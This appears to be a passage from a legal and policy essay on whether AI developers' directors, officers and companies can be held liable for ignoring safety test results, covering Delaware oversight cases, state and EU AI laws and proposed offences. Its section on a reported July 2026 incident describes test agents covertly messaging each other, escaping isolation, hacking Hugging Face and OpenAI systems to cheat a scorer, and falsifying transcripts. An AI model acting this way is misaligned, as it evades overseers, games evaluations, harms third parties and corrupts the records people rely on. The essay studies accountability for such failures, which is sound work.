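The ruling on the false certifications is the hardest to accept. The problem stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023, and management admitted in its 2023 report that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. A reasonable director might have concluded that the plan wasn't working and demanded a different one. But the plaintiffs had to show that the directors knew the job wasn't being done and didn't care, which is different from accepting management's plan for too long.

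The plaintiffs also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely or legally. They relied on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose board allegedly let its chief executive flout mine safety laws for profit. Zurn found nothing like that at Boeing. The company had pushed back its targets when problems arose, which suggested that its leaders listened to the warnings at least some of the time.

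The same reasoning would help the chief executive in variant D, who ordered a fix that proved inadequate. Delaware law treats an inadequate or flawed effort very differently from a conscious disregard of duty, and a failed fix generally counts as an effort. A plaintiff would have to show that the chief executive ordered the fix only for appearances, perhaps because everyone involved knew that nothing useful could be done in three days. Delaware's approach is almost the reverse of the responsible officer doctrine, under which failed fixes did not protect John Park or the DeCosters from liability.

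### Getting the records

A derivative complaint needs specific facts about what the board knew, but shareholders normally can't force a company to hand over its files until a judge has let the case proceed. They can get some documents earlier under section 220 of the corporation statute, which gives shareholders with a proper purpose a right to inspect company records.

Amendments in March 2025 narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now normally inspect only a fixed list of formal documents, which includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials given to the board for those meetings, but not ordinary emails and chat messages. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent. A court can also order the release of other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by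 clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary. Bloomberg Law describes the legislation as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court was considering whether the amendments were constitutional.

In the running example, shareholders would therefore see what the board received, but probably not the safety team's messages asking for eight weeks or the chief executive's reply. If the board received nothing about dangerous capabilities, shareholders could argue, as in *Marchand*, that it had no system for monitoring the company's most serious risk. If it received regular, reassuring summaries, the record would mostly show attentive directors, and the suit would probably fail before anyone outside the company had read the messages.

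The older cases show how much this could matter. Zurn's 2021 ruling on the crashes drew on emails between Boeing's directors and its chief executive, which shareholders would now have trouble getting. The account of the 2011 tests at Blue Bell came from a witness at trial. In the 2026 Boeing case, by contrast, the formal records mostly helped the defence. Jim Beha, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that companies in such cases can, unusually, fill in the evidence in advance by taking good notes. This is sensible advice for an honest board, but less honest boards could also follow it.

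### Getting past the board

A claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. Shareholders must either ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or explain why asking would be futile. Usually they try to show that at least half the directors can't judge the matter impartially, because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or depend on somebody who does. Many oversight suits end at this stage, as the Boeing case did. The 2026 ruling was technically only about whether the plaintiffs could skip the demand.

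This rule can protect a chief executive when the directors are unlikely to be liable. Once Zurn had found that Boeing's directors were unlikely to be liable, she concluded that they could decide for themselves whether to sue the officers, and dismissed the claims against the officers too. The court also dismissed the McDonald's case because the board had tried to deal with the company's culture, even though Laster had already found the claim against Fairhurst strong enough to proceed.

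If the directors in variant A learned of the test result only after the release, they would have done nothing wrong, so they would control any claim against the chief executive. A board that felt deceived might sue, or at least dismiss the chief executive. But it would be suing someone it had chosen, over a product that earns the company money, and courts would generally respect a decision not to sue. Hiding the result from the board would therefore make the chief executive's conduct worse but also make a derivative suit harder to bring. Shareholders would have a better chance at a company whose founder controls the votes, because they could argue that the directors owe their seats to the person they are supposed to judge.

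A board can also hand the decision to a special litigation committee of uninvolved directors. Blue Bell's committee investigated the outbreak and at first decided that the company should pursue the claims itself. In 2024 the committee returned them to the estate of the original plaintiff, Jack Marchand. Frank Favia, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, thinks this strengthened the case, since the company had in effect switched sides.

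If the company goes bankrupt, its old board loses all control of the company's legal claims. Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, failed in 2021 after trouble with federal manufacturing rules. The administrator of its bankruptcy plan then sued its former leaders for failing to oversee compliance, and in September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the oversight claims. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) attributes this result to an unusual direct action. The administrator was suing in the company's own right and did not first have to ask a board to bring the claims. An administrator also typically has the company's internal files, including its messages. The leaders of an AI developer that collapsed after a disaster could be more exposed to this kind of suit than the leaders of one that survived.

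### Settlements and who pays for them

Oversight suits that survive a motion to dismiss tend to settle. Directors of the drug distributor Cencora, whom shareholders accused of ignoring suspiciously large opioid shipments, settled for $111 million. At Meta, shareholders claimed that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored red flags about privacy before the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The trial began in July 2025 and the parties settled on its second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. The settlement was for $190 million, less than 3% of the roughly $8 billion the shareholders had sought, and Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

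The leaders don't necessarily pay these sums themselves. Delaware lets a company cover a leader's legal costs in a derivative suit if the leader acted in good faith. It doesn't let the company cover the damages or settlement, because the company would then be paying itself. Companies therefore buy insurance for their directors and officers that can cover these payments. The directors' insurers funded Boeing's $237.5 million settlement.

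Such policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has made a final finding of it. Leaders and shareholders therefore both have a reason to settle before judgment, because the leaders keep their insurance and the shareholders can be sure of getting paid. If a judge found bad faith after a trial, the insurers might refuse to pay, and the leaders could lose their own savings. But the company might recover less, since few directors can pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

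The Blue Bell defendants are closer to that outcome than most. KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell's Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Marchand's estate puts the company's losses from the outbreak at $346 million, and that Blue Bell's former directors and officers could be personally liable. Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022) describes a ruling that the company's general liability insurers did not have to pay for the suit. Those policies would have covered little of the losses anyway, since each was limited to $5 million per occurrence.

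### Whether the bar is too high

Favia calls oversight liability "almost entirely theoretical" until a court rules after a full trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable despite the damaging testimony in the Blue Bell trial, and called proving bad faith "seemingly insurmountable". Before the trial, law professor Ann Lipton suggested that the court might use the case to explain what boards must do while setting the standard for liability so high that it "has no real bite".

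The 2026 Boeing ruling gives critics more to complain about. The company had already faced consequences for one failure of oversight and promised to do better, so a judge might have expected more vigilance from its board. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) contrasts the ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. In that case, the court accepted that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could add up to one. It also found that waiting a year and a half to end an illegal practice could show bad faith. But Regions Bank's directors had allegedly delayed deliberately while they looked for revenue to replace what the bank would lose. Boeing's directors had made no such choice, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile than they first appear.

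Defenders of the standard say that directors can promise effort but not results. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) argues that Delaware does not require directors to be omniscient or infallible, and that a well-documented, good-faith effort should protect them. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, add that reports about problems under investigation may show that an oversight system is working. They represented Boeing and its directors, so they are not neutral, but their point is a good one. If every warning in a board's files could make its members liable, directors would have an obvious reason to want fewer warnings recorded.

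The defence is convincing for routine reports, and for boards that act on them too slowly or badly. It is weaker when the same serious problem comes back year after year, each time with a new plan. It also does not justify making it so hard for shareholders to see the messages that would show whether the directors were really trying. A court could keep the requirement of bad faith and still let shareholders look for evidence of it.

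Delaware also has a commercial reason not to be too strict with directors, because companies can reincorporate in other states. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents the Boeing ruling as significant at a time when other states are telling companies that Delaware is too hard on directors. Texas presumes by statute that directors act in good faith, and plaintiffs there must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. SpaceX, one of the AI developers that Public Citizen sued in November, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

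## Whether the oversight duty covers an AI company's safety tests

Suppose the directors in the running example had read the cyber report themselves, seen a score of 6 against a threshold of 5, and let the release go ahead. Shareholders who sued them would have to identify the law the company was breaking. Delaware courts enforce the duty of oversight when directors ignore signs of illegality, but rarely when they ignore signs that a lawful decision may turn out badly. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, ignoring a bad test result may be a protected business decision.

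### Business risk and legal risk

The distinction comes largely from a 2009 case in which Citigroup shareholders sued the directors for failing to see how much the bank could lose on subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims, partly because a judge can hardly ever tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk properly.

A 2022 case, *Bingle*, closely resembles the hospital example. Hackers had used SolarWinds's software to get into its customers' networks, and shareholders blamed the directors for weak security. The court held that how much effort a company puts into stopping criminals is a business question, unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise. The judge knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might.

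The court reached the opposite result in *Clovis* (2019). Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug, and its trial's rules allowed it to count only confirmed responses to treatment. Its directors allegedly ignored signs that managers were also counting unconfirmed ones. The court let the claim proceed because drug regulation made reporting test results a legal matter.

Zurn relied on all three cases in the 2026 Boeing ruling, and quoted an earlier judge's remark that business risks are "shades of gray" while legal compliance risks are "black and white". On this approach, a warning that a model might help someone attack a hospital would concern a business risk, because the product is lawful. But she also described a red flag as a sign that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Shareholders could argue from the second half of that phrase that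 a terrible enough business risk should count. They would be unwise to depend on this argument, because other rulings she cited require obvious legal violations.

### Laws that make a test result a legal matter

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that violates its own framework therefore breaks the law, even though the act doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

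If the invented developer's framework blocks release at a score of 5 until safeguards are ready, releasing the model after three days is illegal under SB 53. Directors who knowingly allow the release can't defend it as a business judgment, because Delaware gives them no discretion to make the company break the law, even when that is profitable. Only California's attorney general can sue for the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. Shareholders could still bring a derivative suit, because they would be suing the leaders for disloyalty rather than enforcing SB 53. They could claim the company's losses from the illegal release, which might include whatever it paid the patients' families.

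Whether the release breaks SB 53 depends on how the company worded its framework. The safety team's request for eight weeks is not a rule, and a framework may let the chief executive overrule the team. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A chief executive could in principle raise the threshold from 5 to 7 on day two, release the model on day three and explain the change a month later. A judge might well see this as evidence of bad faith, but a violation of SB 53 would be harder to prove.

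New York and the European Union have similar laws:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow the published framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Follow the published framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
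| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All these fines fall on the company, and none of the three laws fines a director or officer for ignoring a test result. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

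The European rules are the most demanding because they require a company to reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public) regardless of what it promised in its framework. A developer that learns of such a danger and does nothing may break European law even if its own rules allowed the release. A Delaware court would probably also treat a knowing breach of European law as lawbreaking, though no AI case has tested this. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks signatories to assign oversight of these risks at board level, but Meta refused to sign it.

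### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

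Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it came with no enforcement mechanism, and ignoring it would not in itself be illegal. The text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

The accord could still matter in a derivative suit because of the records it creates. If an auditor told the committee that managers were releasing models in breach of the framework, the directors would have a clear warning of illegality in a document that shareholders could obtain. A company that signed the accord but never set up the committee would resemble Blue Bell, whose board had no food safety committee. But a committee that meets often and keeps good minutes could protect directors, as Boeing's did.

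### Who could sue at each developer

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which greatly increased the number of people who could bring a derivative suit. But Delaware requires the plaintiff in such a suit to have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong, so investors who first bought in November can't bring one over earlier releases.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Those people would seem to include the hospital's patients, but only shareholders can enforce the duty. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An ordinary oversight claim has no such ownership threshold. Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance these interests doesn't count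 as bad faith, so the charter can protect directors from paying damages for it.

OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for this arrangement in October 2025. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

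This may be the strictest duty that any AI company's directors have. At most companies, directors can defend a risky release by saying that they honestly thought the revenue was worth it. OpenAI's directors would come close to admitting, if they said this, that they had considered revenue when they were required to ignore it. The attorneys general are the natural enforcers of the conditions, since they negotiated them and supervise charities. Shareholders are less likely to enforce them, because many would have gained from the release.

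Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have long been Delaware companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. That control can help shareholders bring a suit without the board's approval. But in a 2021 case about Zuckerberg's plan to issue new shares, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because it found that enough of the directors could consider a suit impartially.

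SpaceX's shareholders may find it hardest to bring a derivative suit. The company is incorporated in Texas, which lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for derivative plaintiffs. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, adopted the full 3% in 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion in shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the minimum, but very few groups could do so without large investment funds.

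### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, on thousands of agents (copies of a model equipped with tools). It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. These agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

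*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

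OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several occasions when its staff saw part of the problem:

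- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt it, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.
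- On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led staff to stop the test. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

The agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, without realising that its own agents were responsible.

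OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board in early July. The outside investigation can't settle what the leaders knew, because it covered the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on one week in July. They gave the company the right to redact non-public information, but say they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

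The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that employees said the company took no extra precautions. They also said that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

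### Whether OpenAI's reporting system failed

A shareholder could argue that OpenAI, like Blue Bell, had plenty of monitoring but no reliable way to get bad news to the top. After the incident, OpenAI began writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a test. This suggests the earlier rules had a serious gap.

Even with a gap, OpenAI was far from having no oversight system. It already had monitoring tools, an incident response plan, an internal safety group and a board-level safety committee. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June seem to have misjudged an unfamiliar problem, and Delaware law doesn't treat a bad judgment by on-call staff as bad faith by directors. No public evidence shows that the board saw the May or June warnings. OpenAI's response after 20 July would also help the directors, since on 25 July the company stopped all training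 and use of the research model mainly responsible.

The officers who received the emails are in a weaker position. The emails warned about poor monitoring during tests, which is quite close to what went wrong in July, so they are more relevant than many of the warnings in the Boeing case, which had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Shareholders would still have to prove that the officers knew they were neglecting their job, rather than simply thinking the employees were wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. This long history makes it harder for the officers to claim they were surprised, but general complaints about security may be too vague to count as red flags.

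They would also need to show a legal risk. SB 53 apparently doesn't help, since it did not cover the attack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). This is probably because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

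Computer crime law may be more useful. A class action against OpenAI alleges that the attack broke California's law against unauthorised computer access, and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the courts agree, a developer whose agents break into other people's computers may itself be breaking the law. Containing agents would then be a matter of legal compliance, much as keeping listeria out of ice cream is. This argument is easier to make for agents the developer controls than for the hospital attack, where the agent belonged to a customer. If the customer had ordered that attack, *Bingle* would help the defence.

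Based on the public evidence, I expect a claim against OpenAI's directors would fail. A claim against its officers would depend on the emails and on what the officers did after reading them.

### Whether other boards are now on notice

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Google has reported a similar incident. Directors of leading AI companies can no longer plausibly claim that they haven't heard of the problem.

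Zurn repeated the rule that general risks are not red flags of a specific corporate trauma, so the OpenAI incident isn't a red flag at every other company. Alphabet's directors can learn from news about OpenAI's agents that containment can fail, but not that Alphabet's own containment is failing. The incident does make it harder for a board to defend having no reporting system at all. Containment is now so obviously important that a board with no way to hear about escaped agents would have trouble showing that it had made a good-faith effort.

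An escape by a company's own AI agents puts its directors on much stronger notice. If OpenAI's agents escaped again through a similar gap, shareholders would ask whether the directors had checked that managers carried out the repairs promised in August. Directors who had received progress reports and pressed for answers would have a good defence, even if the repairs failed. If they had accepted the plan and never raised it again, they would face a serious risk of liability.

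The July incident would be less useful to shareholders in the hospital example. A red flag has to concern something similar to what later went wrong, and escaping from a test is different from helping a customer commit a crime. If the customer's agent had attacked the hospital without being told to, the two incidents would be much more similar.

### Whether the duty should be wider

Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes how people prove good faith but not the legal standard. He focuses mainly on companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance. Directors don't need to understand such a system's internal workings, but they must make a good-faith effort to have someone validate it, review it and escalate problems. They can't be liable for ignoring a warning that never appeared, but they may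 be liable for ignoring signs that the monitoring is broken, such as a sudden fall in alerts or a whistleblower's complaint that contradicts the system's results.

This idea applies well to safety tests. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A director who knows this has reason to ask how the company can trust its test records, including the reassuring ones. Failing to ask once would probably be carelessness, but refusing to investigate after repeated warnings could suggest bad faith.

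Critics could reply that better evidence helps little if the law protects the decision itself. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants robust legal liability partly because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Dangerous models may also threaten a company's survival, which seems different from an ordinary business risk, but Citigroup's directors won even though its losses were also enormous.

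Legal risk is also increasingly hard to separate from business risk. SB 53 makes it illegal to break a framework, yet frameworks often require judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A chief executive who thinks a score of 6 out of 20 was a fluke may be making a business judgment about whether the company is about to break the law. Delaware courts would probably defer to that judgment if the executive honestly held it.

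Matera seems right about the current law, and there are good reasons not to ask judges to widen the duty. Judges would have to decide after a disaster how much risk was too much, and any damages would still go to the company instead of the victims. A legislature could deal with the first problem by making certain releases illegal. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Under a ban like that, directors who approved a release they believed to be unreasonably dangerous would be breaking the law, and Delaware's existing duty would cover them.

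## Offences and legal shields proposed for AI developers

A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers as OpenAI's agents did in July would almost certainly be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

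Legislators and campaigners have proposed new offences and new grounds for lawsuits, while a few bills would instead protect developers from being sued. The proposals differ greatly in how much fault they require. Most are aimed at companies, so even a strict one might not make a chief executive liable for ignoring a test result.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would extend the hacking law to the people and companies behind AI agents. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent if the developer knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that the liability would be both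 criminal and civil, and that state attorneys general and the federal government could both prosecute.

Hawley presented the plan as a law against reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The part about developers is closer to negligence than recklessness, because a developer that never thought about hacking could still be guilty if it should have thought about it.

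In variant A, where the chief executive read the report and overruled it, the report would prove half of the case against the company, namely that the model could hack and that the company knew it. The model broke into 6 of 20 simulated networks, but even a score of 4, below the threshold, would have proved this. The report is much weaker evidence of whether the safeguards on the released model were reasonable, especially if the testers had switched them off. The safety team's request for eight weeks is better evidence on that point, particularly if the team listed the safeguards it wanted to build.

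Developers may soon be unable to deny that they knew what their agents could do. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they might. He was arguing that prosecutors could use existing law, but the argument is weaker there because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing about a particular break-in. It is much stronger under a bill that requires knowledge only of what the agents were capable of.

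Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, but the bill makes "operators" and "developers" liable, and those will usually be companies. To convict the chief executive, a prosecutor would have to show that the executive personally counted as a developer or took part in the company's offence. That seems possible in variant A and difficult in variant B, where a manager stopped the report. The responsible officer doctrine probably wouldn't help the prosecutor, since it applies to public-welfare offences and hacking is a more serious kind of crime. If Congress wants executives to face prison, it would be safer to say so in the statute.

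The bill is also unclear about whether "recklessly" describes the software or its operator. It is hard to say what recklessness means for software, but if the word describes the operator, the prosecutor has to prove what the operator was thinking. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The user knew he was running an agent but may have had no idea it would do that, so his guilt under a law like this one could depend on which reading a court chose.

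Congress could fix that with better drafting. "Reasonable safeguards" is also vague, but courts have long experience deciding what is reasonable, and they could look at a developer's own safety framework and at what its rivals do.

The political objection is that liability would slow American companies down. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego replied that he doubted China's government, which restricts its internet so severely, would let rogue agents run free. A duty to add reasonable safeguards is also much less restrictive than a pause. In the running example, it might cause an eight-week delay.

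Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. The bill will be hard to pass because the White House argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

### Crimes that require knowledge

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed Senator Hawley's GUARD Act on 30 April, according to his office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The new crimes would cover companies that "knowingly" offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from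 AI Chatbots*).

An ignored test could be powerful evidence of what a company knew. If testers posing as 13-year-olds got sexual replies in a third of conversations, and the company launched the product unchanged, it could hardly deny knowing what the product did. A company that had ordered a fix before launch, as in variant D, could say it believed the problem was gone. The chief executive would face little direct legal risk, because the penalties apply to companies.

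Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose state is already suing OpenAI and Altman, proposed a broader rule on 8 September. It would make AI companies criminally responsible when their chatbots participate in crimes, according to Nair (2026), *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*. An ignored safety evaluation would be central to the prosecution if the legislature required only recklessness, but a bad test score doesn't show the intention to help that ordinary accomplice law requires.

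### The Illinois shield

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from lawsuits over mass harm unless they acted intentionally or recklessly.

Two deaths are probably too few to count as mass harm, so suppose the agent in the running example had disabled fifty hospitals and killed several hundred patients. The families could normally sue the developer for negligence, and the ignored report would be helpful evidence. Under the shield they would have to prove recklessness, and their claim would depend on the report. They would have a good chance in variant A, given the lower civil standard of proof. In variant B the company could argue that nobody who decided on the release knew of the danger, and the families might recover nothing unless the court treated the manager's knowledge as the company's. A developer that made an honest but inadequate fix, as in variant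 D, would normally keep the shield.

The obvious objection to the shield is that a careless developer would be liable for killing two people but not for killing several hundred. Supporters can reply that one mistake could otherwise bankrupt a company whose products benefit millions, and that victims could still sue over the worst conduct. That may be a reason to cap damages, but it is no reason to leave the victims of a careless company with nothing, when they are even less able to bear the loss than the company is. Unless the shield also covered officers, victims' families could still sue the chief executive personally for negligence, which the bill's supporters presumably don't expect.

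In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill that would shield AI developers from certain civil suits. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports that developers would have to publish their models' design specifications to qualify. If that were the only condition, a company that had published its specifications would keep its protection even if a leader ignored an alarming test result.

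### Making the company prove it was careful

Slabe proposes an offence that would not require proof of what anyone knew. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused or materially contributed to harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover an agent that escaped during testing. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

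Slabe's proposal is based on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, under which a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation escapes conviction if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. The British offence requires a human fraudster, whom Slabe replaces with the AI system. The system's state of mind wouldn't matter.

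The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested a simpler change: treating an AI system's conduct as the company's own, like an employee's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. A court would also have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, which are slow and expensive to investigate.

If two deaths met the threshold, prosecutors using Slabe's offence would not have to prove what eight more weeks would have achieved, which is the hardest part of the hospital prosecution. In variant A, the company would have to explain why it was reasonable to release the model after three days, against its own framework and its experts' advice. It might still win if the model already had good safeguards, since the report shows only that the chief executive refused to wait for more. In variant B, the company couldn't simply blame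 the manager, because a careful company would have had a way to get the result to the person making the decision.

The offence would work especially well in variant C, where the chief executive told staff not to send written results. Missing records usually help a defendant because the prosecution has less evidence. For this offence, however, the company would need records to prove that it had been careful, so the order would damage its defence. In variant E there would be no offence, since nobody was harmed.

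Some people will object to requiring a defendant to prove its innocence. Slabe answers that the company has the evidence. This is a good argument when the defendant is a company, which can't be imprisoned, but it would be much less convincing if the defendant were a chief executive facing years in prison.

A remaining objection is that the company would be punished but its leaders would not. Slabe argues that a conviction also affects the people behind the company, because it puts shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. Courts could also put the company on probation or order it to withdraw a model. But damage to careers is an unreliable punishment. At PG&E, a successor answered for the fire, and a founder who controls the votes may keep his job. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers can get up to 25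 years in prison where negligence causes a death.

### Warren's bill to jail negligent executives

The closest American model for punishing leaders directly is Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act of 2019, which never passed. It would have let courts imprison executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue for up to a year if they negligently allowed the company to break the law, and for up to three years for a second offence. Prosecutors could generally have charged an executive only after the company had been convicted of a crime or had settled a criminal case. A civil violation could also have counted if it affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or any state.

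On these terms, an ignored evaluation would be strong evidence against the chief executive, but it wouldn't show that the company had broken the law. In variant A, overruling the safety team without a good reason looks negligent, and an honest but unreasonable belief that the test was flawed would be no defence. But releasing the model isn't a crime, and an attack on one hospital would probably not qualify as a civil violation either, because 1% of the population is more than 5,000 people even in Wyoming, the least populous state. Warren's approach could be quite effective if combined with a law like the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would create an offence that the company could commit.

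The main objections are that prison is too harsh for carelessness and that it might deter talented people from running large companies. The one-year maximum partly answers these objections. So does the experience of the food and drug industries, where executives already face prison on similar or weaker proof of fault and companies still find people to run them. A harder objection to answer is that jurors will see negligence in any decision that turned out badly. A chief executive who delayed a release by eight weeks and added safeguards might still struggle to persuade jurors, after a disaster, that the delay was long enough.

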